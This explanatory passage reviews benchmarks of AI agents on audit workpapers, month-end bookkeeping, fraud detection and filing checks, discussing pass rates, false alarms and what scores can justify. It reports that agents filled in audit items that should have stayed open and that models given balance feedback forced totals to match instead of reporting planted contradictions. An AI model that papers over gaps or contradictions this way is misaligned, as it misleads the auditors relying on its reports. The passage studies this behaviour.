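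- They relied on weak evidence, such as checking what customers owed against the client's own list of receipts instead of a bank statement.
- They were reluctant to leave an item open. When a procedure called for transactions after the year end and the folder had none, agents tested transactions from the year itself instead of recording that they could not do the procedure.

The auditors repeated only some of the tests and did not report how common each error was. Relying on weak evidence is probably the most dangerous of the four errors in an audit of the manufacturer, because a manager who invented the £40,000 sale could also add a false payment to the client's list of receipts. Filling in an item that should stay open is also hard to catch, because a row with the wrong year's transactions looks finished.

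The workpapers were also harder to review than they should have been. Agents wrote too much about how they had reached an answer and were less clear about what the evidence showed. They often used sentence fragments and formatted cells badly.

Success varied enormously between areas of the audit. The pass rates below are averages across all eleven models:

| Workpaper | Strict pass rate | Median agent time | Estimated time by hand |
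|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness of journal entries | 94.51% | 7 minutes | 2–4 hours |
| Accounts payable | 68.18% | 9 minutes | 4–6 hours |
| Cash | 56.06% | 8 minutes | 3–5 hours |
| Fixed assets | 54.17% | 8 minutes | 2–4 hours |
| Debt | 52.08% | 8 minutes | 3–5 hours |
| Risky journal entries | 16.86% | 12 minutes | 6–10 hours |
| Revenue | 7.58% | 10 minutes | 8–12 hours |
| Accounts receivable | 4.17% | 12 minutes | 6–10 hours |

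Claude Opus 5.5 was also weakest on revenue and accounts receivable (the money customers owe), earning 87.60% and 89.43% partial credit, compared with more than 95% in every other area. The false sale would appear in both revenue and receivables. The overall 69% pass rate would therefore overstate how well the agent does on workpapers where invented sales are likely to show up, and understate how well it does on routine work such as checking that the list of journal entries is complete.

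### Failures that repeat

Claude Opus 5.5 passed all eight attempts on 44.44% of the tasks. If every attempt had an independent 69.17% chance of passing, it would have managed this on only about 5% of them:

0.6917⁸ ≈ 0.05

Its successes and failures therefore cluster in particular tasks. Based on the published rates, it passed 20 of the 45 workpapers every time, passed 19 some of the time, and never passed the other 6. Those six account for 48 of its 111 failed attempts.

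This limits what a firm can learn by running the agent again and comparing the answers. On the 19 workpapers with mixed results, a second attempt may differ from the first and alert a reviewer. But any new attempt at the six workpapers the agent never passed is likely to be wrong too. Two wrong attempts might disagree and so warn the reviewer, but an agent that stops at the same unhelpful schedule each time will reach the same wrong conclusion. Huang and colleagues do not report how often repeated failures matched, so a firm cannot take agreement between two runs as confirmation.

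Clustered failures also have an advantage, because a firm can use tests to find the jobs an agent always gets right and send its reviewers to the others. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have similar strict pass rates, at 28.89% and 27.50%. But Gemini 3.8 Flash passed eight workpapers on every attempt, while Kimi K3 did not pass any of them consistently. This makes it easier for a firm to plan its reviews around Gemini 3.8 Flash's failures.

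### When an agent reviews the workpaper

For each of the 45 review tasks, Huang and colleagues gave ten models a workpaper completed by a randomly chosen model and told them to correct any errors and preserve the correct work. Before review, 13 of the 45 workpapers (28.89%) passed every check. After Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed them, 28 passed (62.22%), and partial credit rose from 87.34% to 94.57%.

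The review cut the share of failed checks from 12.66% to 5.43%, a net reduction of 57%, but 17 of the 45 workpapers still failed at least one check. Most other models helped much less. Grok 4.6 raised the share of workpapers that passed to 46.67%, while GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3 each reached only 33.33%, a net gain of two workpapers. Some workpapers scored lower after review, so AI reviewers, like human ones, can introduce errors.

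Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69.17% of workpapers when it prepared them itself, but only 62.22% when it corrected another model's drafts. The gap was wider for GPT-6 Astra, at 43.61% against 33.33%. The drafts may have influenced these models in the way that an AI's answer can influence a human reviewer. However, GLM-5.2 did better as a reviewer. Each model reviewed each workpaper only once, so a difference of three or four workpapers could be luck.

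Still, a firm that has a strong agent but doubts the quality of a draft could try having the agent prepare its own version without seeing the draft, then compare the two. The experiment did not test this. It also did not have human auditors review the same workpapers, so it cannot show whether an AI reviewer catches more faults than a person.

### Minutes for the agent, hours for the auditor

Agents took a median of seven to twelve minutes, depending on the area, while auditors would take an estimated two to twelve hours. A revenue workpaper takes eight to twelve hours by hand, so using an agent could save a firm half a day even if the agent's work needed four hours of corrections.

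The comparison is rough. The auditors' times are estimates based on a limited number of workpapers that people of varying experience completed without AI or automation tools, although many real audit teams already use some automation. The estimates also exclude senior review, the corrections that follow it, and time spent waiting for clients. A trainee's workpaper needs review too, so the comparison is between two first drafts. The time saved depends on how much more correction the agent's draft needs than the trainee's, which nobody has measured.

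Agents may also be slower in the software that auditors use. In the main experiment, they typed commands, but many business applications require a mouse and keyboard. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra complete eight workpapers at one company through a desktop computer's graphical interface, it took 283 minutes, compared with an average of 65 when it could type commands. The strict pass rates were similar, at 50.00% with the graphical interface and 54.69% with commands.

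### Closing the books at ten invented companies

The other test, APEX-Accounting, covers the month-end close, when a company's accountants bring the ledger up to date and check it against other records. Mercor, which hires professionals to write tests and training data for AI, built it with Ramp, which makes AI software for accountants. Kern, Bennett and colleagues announced it on 31 July 2026 in *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting*. The test excludes audit and tax, but it is relevant to auditors because they will later have to test ledger entries made by AI agents.

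The paper describes 160 tasks, 16 at each of ten fictional companies. The agent reconciles two sets of records in 61 tasks, prepares schedules and calculates accruals (costs incurred but not yet recorded) in 45, explains differences from a budget or an earlier period in 28, and posts transactions in 26. The requests are short and don't specify a method or list the files needed. On average, the agent has to find 7.5 files and meet 13.7 criteria per task. A language model grades the work, and its grades matched the majority judgment of three human experts on 97.1% of the criteria they checked.

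Nine models attempted each of the 160 tasks eight times. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 earned the most partial credit, 56.4%, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 with 52.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 51.5%. Complete solutions were rare, and the highest strict pass rate was Claude Fable 5's 9.5%. Muse Spark 1.1 solved 21.5% of tasks at least once, the most of any model. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of solving a task in all eight attempts (pass^8), but that was only 2.6%, or about four tasks. On 93 tasks, no model produced a complete solution in any attempt.

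In one public sample task, Muse Spark 1.1 had to check whether a law firm had correctly recorded costs it had advanced to clients. The agent found that the ledger and the supporting schedule both showed zero. It also matched several other balances and corrected labels on $2,950 of transactions, then concluded that the accounts needed no change. But the firm had recorded $23,500 of outside lawyers' fees as an ordinary expense instead of an advance to a client. The ledger and the schedule agreed because neither included the fees. The agent had found the bills but never opened the contract addendum that governed them. It met 11 of the 24 criteria.

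When the best models scored poorly, they had usually found the right documents but reasoned badly about them. Benchek and colleagues used an AI judge to classify 74 low-scoring attempts by the top three models. Faulty reasoning accounted for 59% of Muse Spark 1.1's failures, 75% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 79% of Claude Fable 5's. These percentages are only a rough guide because the sample is small and an AI did the classifying. In one case, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. In seven cases, a model worked out the right figure but later dropped or contradicted it.

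A bigger budget helped some models much more than others. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.8% with a $1 limit per task and 55.2% with a $50 limit. Over the same range, Muse Spark 1.1 gained only 4.7 percentage points, because it was cheap enough to do most of the work for a dollar. Running the models in software that Mercor and Ramp designed for accounting raised scores by an average of only 1.2 points.

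### Why the bookkeeping scores are so much lower

The gap in scores must come mostly from the tasks and how the graders marked them, rather than from the models, because two models took both tests and scored much lower on bookkeeping. GPT-5.6 Sol earned 89.41% partial credit on the audit workpapers at medium effort and 51.5% on the bookkeeping tasks at maximum effort. GLM-5.2 fell from 87.56% to 42.7%, also with higher effort on bookkeeping.

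Mercor chose hard tasks. Its experts wrote 599 candidate tasks, and leading models scored consistently high on them. Benchek and colleagues then kept the companies whose tasks had the lowest scores across three of those models. This makes it easier to tell strong models apart, but 56.4% is therefore not an estimate of how an agent would do on a typical month-end close. Huang's team did not report filtering its tasks by difficulty, and it graded only the parts of workpapers that had well-defined answers.

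Instructions also matter. A FinancialAuditBench agent receives a plan and a template, so somebody has already decided which tests to do. An APEX-Accounting agent has to choose its own method, and the experts planted contradictions in the files to catch careless work. Audit firms usually give juniors a plan, so FinancialAuditBench is closer to how a firm would probably use an agent, while APEX-Accounting is closer to giving an agent a difficult job with only a one-paragraph email as instructions.

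The longer rubrics explain little of the difference in strict pass rates. If each check passes 95.84% of the time, going from ten independent checks to fourteen would lower the strict pass rate from 65% to about 55%, which is still far above 9.5%.

Neither test measures whether an agent asks for help at the right time. Mercor removed 24 tasks in which the agent should have refused or asked a question, and the audit agents could not contact the client. Good junior auditors ask questions often, so the scores would understate the ability of an agent that did this well. However, the audit agents' reluctance to leave items open suggests that many agents do not ask when they should.

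### Newer models and a changed test

Mercor has since changed the bookkeeping test, so the latest scores cannot be compared directly with the July results. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* lists 100 tasks with 1,475 criteria. The main score is now an average of four attempts instead of three, and the AI judge penalises an agent for hedging across several answers. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* lists audit workpapers and tax treatment among the tasks, which contradicts the paper and the July announcement. The paper is the better guide to the July results because it defines and counts every category of task.

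Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon first on the 100-task version in November 2026, with 71.5% partial credit. Gemini 4 Carbon had 70.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 had 70.4%. Each score has a margin of error of nearly five points, so the three are effectively tied.

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 14 points higher than Claude Fable 5 did in July. Some of that increase may come from the change in tasks, but better models very likely account for part of it. Huang and colleagues did not test Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so the scores they report may also understate what the best agents can now do. Mercor still reports that the best models fully complete only a small share of bookkeeping tasks on the first try.

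### Right entry, wrong document

In *FinBalance*, Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied an earlier stage of bookkeeping. They gave six models invoices, bank statements and contracts and had them write journal entries, cite the supporting documents and produce a balance sheet. The best model got 46% of balance sheets exactly right. All six are older or smaller than today's leading models, so that figure is out of date as a measure of what AI can do. The experiments are still useful because they changed one condition at a time.

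When Google's Gemini 3 Flash recorded the right accounts and amount, it cited the wrong documents 52% of the time. Wrong citations waste reviewers' time or falsely reassure them. Stronger instructions to cite carefully lowered the error rate by only 1.4 percentage points, while removing the irrelevant documents lowered it by 26.4. An audit firm may therefore get better citations by removing irrelevant documents from the folder it gives an agent than by rewriting the prompt.

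Difficulty had an even larger effect. Gemini 3 Flash produced an exact balance sheet for about nine in ten of the easiest cases and almost none of the hardest. Its average could therefore be very high or very low depending on the mix of cases, which supports the explanation for the gap between the two larger tests.

Tumpati and colleagues also had a program recalculate the balance sheet from the model's own entries, show the model where its reported totals differed, and give it one chance to revise. This raised the share of exact balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points for three models.

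But the same feedback made the models worse in cases where the researchers had planted a contradiction between the documents and the right response was to report it instead of producing a balance sheet. The share of contradictions correctly identified fell by 52 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 17 for Qwen 3 235B and 13 for Gemini 3 Flash, though the Gemini drop could be chance. When the feedback drew attention to mismatched totals, the models made the totals match instead of reporting the contradiction.

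An audit firm that adds a similar check should test separately whether its agent still reports conflicting documents. Otherwise the agent may reconcile an invoice with a shipping record without reporting the mismatch that would have led an auditor to the false sale.

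## How language models score on fraud detection and filing checks

FinancialAuditBench and APEX-Accounting measure how much of an assigned task an agent gets right. Fraud detection requires separating a few fraudulent accounts from many legitimate ones. A single score cannot describe how well an agent does this, because a model can catch every fraud by flagging every company or avoid all false accusations by flagging none.

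Researchers need to measure both a model's sensitivity, which is the share of fraudulent cases it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of honest cases it does not flag. A test can measure specificity only if it includes honest cases, and some recent tests include none.

### What a flag means when fraud is rare

Suppose a regulator runs a model over 10,000 company filings, 1% of them fraudulent. The model has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

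| Filings | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only about 15% of the flags are right:

90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 0.15

Most flags are false because honest cases far outnumber fraudulent ones, as in the enforcement example. Raising sensitivity to 100% would increase the share of flags that are correct to only 17%, while raising specificity to 99% would increase it to 48%.

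Flags that are right 15% of the time can still be useful. An inspector with time for 585 files would find 90 frauds by checking flagged files, compared with about six by choosing files at random.

The share of correct flags also depends on the mix of cases. If half the filings were fraudulent, about 95% of the same model's flags would be right. Known frauds are scarce, so researchers often build test sets with roughly equal numbers of fraudulent and honest cases. The share of correct flags would be much lower among a firm's own clients, where fraud is rarer.

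### A test in which every company is guilty

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *AuditFraudBench*, tested eight models on real misconduct. They started from the enforcement releases in which the SEC describes accounting violations, and matched them with the companies' original filings and, where they could find them, the corrected versions. The result covers 84 companies and has three tasks:

| Question | What the model sees | Cases | Accuracy, all models | GPT-5.5 |
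|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does management's explanation account for the change in the figures? | Original figures, corrected figures and the explanation | 34 | 97–100% | 100% |
| Is this passage misleading? | The passage alone | 294 | 4–25% | 4% |
| Which of five types of manipulation is this? | A description of the misconduct | 295 | 42–52% | 52% |

Neither the near-perfect scores on explanations nor the low scores on passages show whether the models can tell a misleading statement from an honest one, because the correct answer is "misleading" in every case in both tasks. A program that always answered "misleading" would score 100% on both without being able to make that distinction. Accuracy here measures only sensitivity, since no model could raise a false alarm. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that every case is misleading and urge caution about the near-perfect scores, but they still read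 the low scores as evidence that models struggle to detect misleading passages.

The prompts probably explain much of the gap. For MQ Associates, the prompt shows a 2002 profit of $1.2 million corrected to a loss of $3.7 million, next to a passage about how many centres the company opened between 1997 and 2000. A reader who knows nothing about the fraud can see that the passage does not explain the correction.

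A passage judged alone may contain no evidence of misconduct. One from Tribune, a newspaper and broadcasting company, attributes a 2% rise in revenue to several parts of the business but does not mention the misconduct, which was that two of the company's newspapers had inflated their paid circulation. DeepSeek V4 Flash classified the passage as not misleading, and an experienced auditor with only that paragraph might well have agreed. GPT-5.5's 4% could mean that it fails to recognise deception or that it sensibly avoids flagging a company without evidence. Adding passages from honest companies would show how often each model wrongly flags them, and supplying the rest of the filing would give each model a fairer chance to detect what a passage leaves out.

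GPT-5.5 scored 52% on naming the type of manipulation, compared with the 37% it would have scored by always choosing the most common type, improper timing of revenue. But the model started from a description of the misconduct, which means that investigators had already detected the fraud.

Some of the categories also overlap, and a forensic accountant could defend either of two answers for Tribune's fictitious newspaper sales. GPT-5.5 classified them as revenue timing, which the prompt defines as including "fictitious sales". The reference answer was "narrative distortion", because circulation is not itself a revenue figure.

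### Tests that include honest accounts

In *EDINET-Bench*, Sugiura, Ishida and colleagues (2025) tested models on 224 annual reports from Japanese companies, 122 of them fraudulent and 102 not. The models, which included GPT-5, did only marginally better than logistic regression, a simple statistical method. The researchers concluded that giving a model only an annual report is not enough for it to detect fraud. An auditor would also have the ledger, bank confirmations and the chance to question staff.

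Even this test cannot measure false alarms perfectly. To find frauds, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read companies' reasons for amending old reports. They checked the fraud labels by hand and found that fewer than 5% seemed wrong. They drew the non-fraud reports at random from those they had not identified as fraudulent. If one of these contains an undiscovered fraud and a model flags it, the test counts that correct answer as a false alarm.

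False alarms were the main problem when models checked whether financial statements add up. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) took statements from 43 large American companies and made 62 altered versions, each with one changed figure. In nine of 14 complete model runs, the model flagged at least 95% of the unaltered statements. GPT-5.5 flagged all 43, although it had found almost nothing wrong with the misleading passages in AuditFraudBench. A firm therefore cannot assume that a model's error rate on one task will hold for another.

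The prompt and the data together produced many of these false alarms. Panda's prompt listed relationships to check, such as whether the parts of a total add up to it, but the simplified statements left out some of the parts. For Cisco, GPT-4.1 added up cash, receivables and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and reported an error because total current assets were $35.0 billion. The other $16.8 billion was in assets that the simplified statement did not list. In 39 of its 41 false alarms, GPT-4.1 had found a real but harmless gap like this one. Panda cautions that a different prompt might produce different results, and has published one for others to test that warns models about missing lines.

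Claude Sonnet 4 was the exception. It caught all 62 altered statements and flagged none of the unaltered ones, though the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged every unaltered statement. Some planted errors were easy to spot, however. For example, a 0.5% change turned $532 million into $534.66 million in a statement that otherwise used whole millions. When Panda rounded the altered figures, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 79% of the errors and still raised no false alarms.

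That is a good result, but 43 unaltered statements are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. With none flagged out of 43, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 8.2%. If one filing in a hundred were faulty, a model with 79% sensitivity and that false-alarm rate would be right in only about 9% of its flags:

(0.01 × 0.79) / (0.01 × 0.79 + 0.99 × 0.082) ≈ 0.09

If the true false-alarm rate were zero, every flag would be right, but the test does not show whether a firm should expect this. The test also covers only figures that contradict each other. The invented £40,000 sale would pass because it raises revenue and receivables together.

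*AuditCopilot* (2025) describes a test with a more realistic mix of 50 anomalies in a synthetic ledger of 5,000 entries. Traditional audit rules raised 942 false alarms. GPT-5-mini found all 50 anomalies but raised 466 false alarms, so about one in ten of its flags was correct. Mistral-8B, a small model, missed very few anomalies and raised 12 false alarms, so about four in five of its flags were correct.

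The models' prompts included results from Isolation Forest, a conventional statistical method for finding unusual items. When the researchers removed those results, false alarms from another small model, Gemma-7B, rose from 32 to 1,973. A firm that replaced its existing statistical checks with a language model could therefore do much worse than one that combined the two.

### When the answer does not fit the form

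A model can also score badly because the grading program cannot read its answer. American listed companies tag each figure in their filings in a format called XBRL, so that software can identify it as, say, revenue or cash. *FINAUDITING* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models, all now old, on 1,102 questions built from errors in real tagged filings. The questions average more than 33,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that models process).

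Scores varied widely across the three tasks. DeepSeek-V3, the best model at finding wrongly chosen tags, listed at least one correct answer for only 12% of the questions. GPT-4o was right 91.8% of the time when asked which of three errors affected the relationship between two tags. The best score for extracting a reported figure and calculating what it should have been was 13.86%.

The researchers limited every answer to 512 tokens, or roughly 400 English words. Some models write out their reasoning first, and if that reasoning uses up the limit, the answer never appears. This may be why Qwen3-32B and Fin-o1-14B, a model trained for finance, both scored 0.00% on the question with three options. Random guessing would have scored about 33%, so a score of zero almost certainly means that the grading program found no usable answers.

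The calculation task provides more direct evidence. Fin-o1-14B had the highest score, 13.86%, despite a format-error rate of 71%. About half of its properly formatted answers were right if that rate refers to all its answers, or about a third if it refers only to the failures.

Format failures would matter to an audit firm because its software could not use the answers either. But a developer can often fix them quickly by raising the limit or having a program reject unreadable answers and ask again, while a model that does not understand the filing needs a much bigger change. To judge a model's ability from a low score, a reader therefore needs to know how many answers were unreadable and how the model did on the rest. The limit probably does not fully explain the low scores here, since GPT-4o followed the format well enough to get 91.8% on one task but found the wrongly chosen tag in only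 9% of the questions on another.

FinAuditing has no error-free filings, so it cannot measure false alarms. Its correct answers come from automated rules that an industry committee uses to check tagged filings, so conventional software had already found every error in it. The test measures how well models read complicated filings, but not whether they would find errors that existing software misses.

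### Why an unexplained flag is weak evidence

In a separate study, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 financial statements together with the transactions behind them. The researchers altered some of the statements by deleting a row, changing a number, adding a row or moving an item to the wrong category. Both models correctly judged every sound statement and every faulty one in the sample. GPT-4 did much less well when it had to explain what was wrong:

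| What GPT-4 got right | One error | Several errors |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the statement was faulty | 100% | 100% |
| The type of error | 90% | 75% |
| The faulty row | 74% | 59% |
| The relevant accounting standard, as first choice | 26% | 19% |
| Every stage, including a corrected statement | 4% | 3% |

The last row works like a strict pass rate. A separate search tool retrieved the accounting standards, so it may have contributed to the wrong citations. Both models are several generations old, and current ones would probably explain errors better.

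The perfect scores in the first row are also partly due to the clean data. Real transaction records are confidential, so Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 invent transactions that added up to the figures in each statement. GPT-3.5 raised no false alarms when given all the data it needed, whereas the much newer GPT-5.5 flagged every unaltered statement in Panda's test, where some lines were missing. Auditors' files are usually incomplete too, at least until someone asks the client for more records.

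Suppose a model flags the manufacturer's accounts as faulty and gives no reason. The auditor does not know whether to examine revenue, inventory or debt, and has to run much the same tests as before. If those tests find nothing, the flag may have been false, or the auditor may have looked in the wrong place. With the earlier figures, the flag raises the chance of fraud from 1% to 15%, which justifies a closer look but not a conclusion about any particular balance.

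If the model instead points to the conflicting dates on the £40,000 sale, the auditor can check both documents, put them in the file and ask the finance director about them. The documents are the audit evidence, and the model only helped find them. A flag without an explanation gives the reviewer nothing to check or raise with the finance director.

A wrong reason can be worse than none, as a case in AuditFraudBench shows. Premier Financial Bancorp had recorded fictitious loans and concealed loan losses. GPT-5.5 correctly classified a passage from its filing as misleading, and the answer counts toward its accuracy score. But its only reason was that the passage gave total assets of $62 million alongside loans of $332 million. An auditor who followed that lead might correct the figure for total assets, decide the problem was solved and never look at the loans.

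Liu and colleagues also tried to measure the quality of explanations by counting how many words each shared with a reference answer, which is a crude measure. For the types of manipulation, the reference was sometimes little more than a list of the laws broken, so a clear account of how the fraud worked could score close to zero.

### Remembering a scandal instead of detecting it

Models may also recognise a famous case from their training data. *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?* (Efe, Sapra and Ahmed, 2026) collected transcripts of 109 calls in which executives discussed results with analysts before their company had to correct its accounts. It matched each with two calls from companies that had made no such correction. Most corrections involve mistakes, not fraud, but any test that uses past cases has the same problem.

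The researchers removed the names of companies and people from the call transcripts and asked a language model which company each one came from. It gave the exact stock-market symbol for 66% of the transcripts. They also measured how often the model gave a higher risk score to the company that later corrected its accounts than to its matched companies, where 50% is chance. The model did so 66.5% of the time with the full transcript and 65.1% with only the company's name and the date. A simple statistical model that used public facts, such as the company's size and whether it had changed auditor, but not the transcript, also reached 65.1%.

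The transcripts may still contain useful information. Adding the language model's score to the public facts improved the ranking by about seven percentage points, and what the model could predict from the name alone explained little of that gain. But the model was released after the corrections, so Efe and colleagues could not rule out that its training data included them.

Using recent documents reduces the problem. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested error detection on more than 900 financial documents from 2025, which the tested models had not seen. This works only until developers train newer models on the same documents, so researchers have to keep replacing the documents.

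### Deciding when the evidence is enough

Auditors and compliance analysts often have to decide whether they know enough to reach a conclusion. *FinRiskAtlas* (Zhong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on this decision, using 680 decision points from 104 completed risk reviews at a company. The human reviewer asked for more evidence at 583 of these points and went ahead with what was in the file at the other 97. The model receives the file as it stood at each decision point and must choose between the same two options. If it requests more evidence, it must specify what evidence is needed.

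A false alarm in this test is an unnecessary request. That does much less harm than an accusation, but it can delay a customer's payment and waste a reviewer's time.

A program that always asked for more evidence would agree with the human reviewers 85.74% of the time. None of the 33 model configurations did better. The researchers therefore also report balanced agreement, which is the average of two agreement rates: one for the points where reviewers asked for more evidence and one for the points where they went ahead. The program that always asked would score 50% on this measure.

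| Model | Agreed when the reviewer asked | Agreed when the reviewer went ahead | Balanced agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Kimi K3 | 89% | 30% | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69% | 49% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89% | 24% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 25% | 54% |

Kimi K3 had the highest balanced score, barely ahead of the small Qwen3-8B, and neither was far above 50%. The models were better at working out what to request. When Kimi K3 asked at a point where the reviewer had also asked, an AI grader gave its requests 87% of the available marks for matching evidence the company later obtained.

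Zhong and colleagues do not claim that the reviewers always made the best choice. A reviewer in a hurry may have gone ahead when another document would have helped, and a more careful model would then lose a mark. The models also had to answer without writing out their reasoning first, which may have lowered their scores. The reviewer went ahead at only 97 decision points, so small differences between models mean little.

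The rest of FinRiskAtlas tests financial knowledge and eleven kinds of review work, and a model's ranking often changes from one test to another. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80.2% on knowledge, close to the best result, but had the lowest score of all 33 configurations, 50.8%, on deciding whether two records describe the same person. Qwen2.5-7B, a far smaller and older model, scored 82% on that task. Zhong and colleagues count unreadable answers as wrong, so formatting may partly explain this low score too. A bank choosing a model to match customers against a sanctions list would need to check the individual answers before rejecting Claude Opus 4.7.

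## What a test score can justify

Suppose the manufacturer's audit firm is considering an agent built on Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 69.17% of the workpapers in FinancialAuditBench. The firm must decide how much of the agent's work its staff should check. Getting from the score to that decision takes several steps, and each needs evidence.

| What the firm needs to know | What FinancialAuditBench provides |
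|---|---|
| Whether the test resembles this audit | Six invented companies in two industries, with no client to question |
| Whether a failed check means an error that matters | About ten checks per workpaper, all counted equally |
| Whether the firm will use the system that took the test | A model with a command line and a short prompt, at medium reasoning effort |
| Whether another competent grader would give a similar score | Auditors' reference answers, with a language model grading the less clear-cut entries |
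| How staff would do on the same work | No human score |
| Whether there are enough cases | 45 workpapers, with eight attempts at each |
| How many of the remaining errors reviewers will catch | No human reviewers |

Huang and colleagues conclude only that agents can help auditors under professional oversight. They do not claim that any model is ready to work alone.

### From the test to the audit

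Huang and colleagues believe that scores on their test correlate with performance in real audits, but they have not measured this. Real clients send irrelevant documents, leave out important ones and take weeks to answer questions. A dishonest client also adapts to the auditor. If the manufacturer's sales manager learns that the agent accepts any shipping record with the right date and amount, he can forge one for every false sale. Nobody at the invented companies tried to fool the agent this way, so its error rate there is a poor guide to how well it would catch such a manager.

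*Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026) gets closer to real work by comparing a model's journal entries with those in a real organisation's ledger. But the ledger reflects the organisation's habits and perhaps its mistakes, so a model that chose a different but defensible account would lose marks.

Scores also vary from company to company. Benchek and colleagues released one practice company for their bookkeeping test, the easiest of the eleven that qualified. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 61.8% partial credit on that company and 48.0% on the ten private ones, while Muse Spark 1.1 scored about 52% on both. A firm therefore cannot estimate an agent's performance on its own clients by applying a standard reduction to the published score.

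Minor and serious errors also lower the pass rate equally, so an agent that makes minor errors in 31% of workpapers could be safer than one that accepts invented sales in 10%. Before using the pass rate, the firm should sort the failed checks by what would have happened if nobody had corrected the errors.

The software around the model can also affect its score. In the bookkeeping test, changing that software made little difference on average, but Grok 4.5 gained 7.5 points and overtook GLM-5.2 when Benchek and colleagues moved it from a simple set-up to one modelled on Ramp's. Neither set-up was the accounting agent Ramp offers. A firm that buys an audit tool should test that tool with the prompts and folders its staff will use, and repeat the test after an update.

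### Graders, metrics and commercial interests

The same model's score can change with the labelling instructions. In *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four models read 253 answers that Japanese companies gave to investors and label how firmly each answer committed the company. The models' labels matched across two versions of the instructions for only 70% to 83% of the answers. Many of the disagreements were about whether an answer was a weak commitment or none at all. For example, a company may say it will consider a higher dividend "positively" out of politeness, without committing to anything.

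The score also depended on the metric. A program that labelled every answer a weak commitment would be right 55% of the time but would score 91% if near misses counted as correct. An audit firm faces a similar problem when it tests whether a model can tell if a contract contains one promise or several. The firm could have two qualified people grade the model's answers separately, and delay relying on the score if their grades would lead to different decisions.

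Even a good grader can distort a strict pass rate. In the bookkeeping test, a language model did the grading and recognised 97.4% of the criteria that an agent had met. If its mistakes were independent, it would give a flawless answer with 14 criteria full marks only about 69% of the time:

0.974¹⁴ ≈ 0.69

Allowing for this would raise the best strict pass rate from 9.5% to roughly 14%, which is still low. But a firm could not use this grader to confirm a 99% success rate, because the grader makes too many mistakes.

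Some test questions are faulty too. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that examined 34,285 tasks from 168 tests. It flagged 25.7% of all the tasks, and 38.4% of those in tests of professional work, for major faults such as a wrong reference answer or missing instructions. Some of the flags are probably wrong. On three tests with lists of known faults, only 41% to 58% of the auditing agent's findings clearly matched the lists, although at least one list was incomplete. Still, removing the flagged tasks raised average scores on two widely used tests of coding agents by nearly 10% and changed the ranking of models. A firm should therefore have someone read a sample of the tasks an agent failed before concluding that the agent was at fault.

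The companies behind these tests also have a commercial interest in the scores. Most of the researchers who built FinancialAuditBench worked at Modus Audit, Ramp makes accounting software, and Mercor has professionals write training data. A company that sells accounting agents benefits when agents do well, while a supplier of training data benefits when models do badly at something more data could fix. Benchek and colleagues may well be right that accounting-specific training is a likely route to better scores, but Mercor stands to benefit from that conclusion because it supplies such training.

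Sceptics can check FinancialAuditBench because it is published. Mercor keeps its 160 tasks private, which makes it harder for developers to train models on the answers, but outsiders then have to trust Mercor's account of the results.

### The missing human score

FinancialAuditBench has no human score to compare with the agent's 69%. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological abilities, asks evaluators to report how people did on the same test. If they have no human results, it asks them to explain why and offer another way to interpret the score. Evaluators could follow the same rule for audit tests.

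*AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI can build AI agents for business tasks. To make the comparison with people fair, it had two people attempt each task under conditions close to the AI's, with a suggested limit of four hours and the same grading procedure. The AI trailed the better of the two people on most tasks. The comparison probably favored the AI, because it used the average of three successful attempts and left out failed ones. The people were also allowed an AI coding assistant, so the test compared AI working alone with people working with AI. That is more useful to an audit firm than a comparison with people who have no AI, since few firms are choosing between AI alone and people without it.

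Benchek and colleagues had independent experts solve 20 of their bookkeeping tasks from scratch to check that the tasks had clear answers. The experts' answers agreed with the reference answers on 19 of the 20 tasks (95%) and on 273 of 276 criteria, while the best model's strict pass rate was 9.5%. The researchers did not present this as a comparison between people and models, and it is unfair to the models because they had picked companies whose tasks models found hard, without regard to whether people did. Twenty tasks is also a very small sample. Even so, these two problems are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

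### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a later version of the agent passes all 45 audit workpapers. If its true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take the upper limit on the failure rate to be the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For 45 workpapers, the exact limit is 6.4%. In other words, the agent could still be getting about one workpaper in 16 wrong. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the firm needs about 300 clean cases, and more if it finds any failures:

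| Failures found | Cases needed to show a failure rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

Even at a 1% failure rate, an audit file with sixty such workpapers would have about a 45% chance of containing at least one that is faulty.

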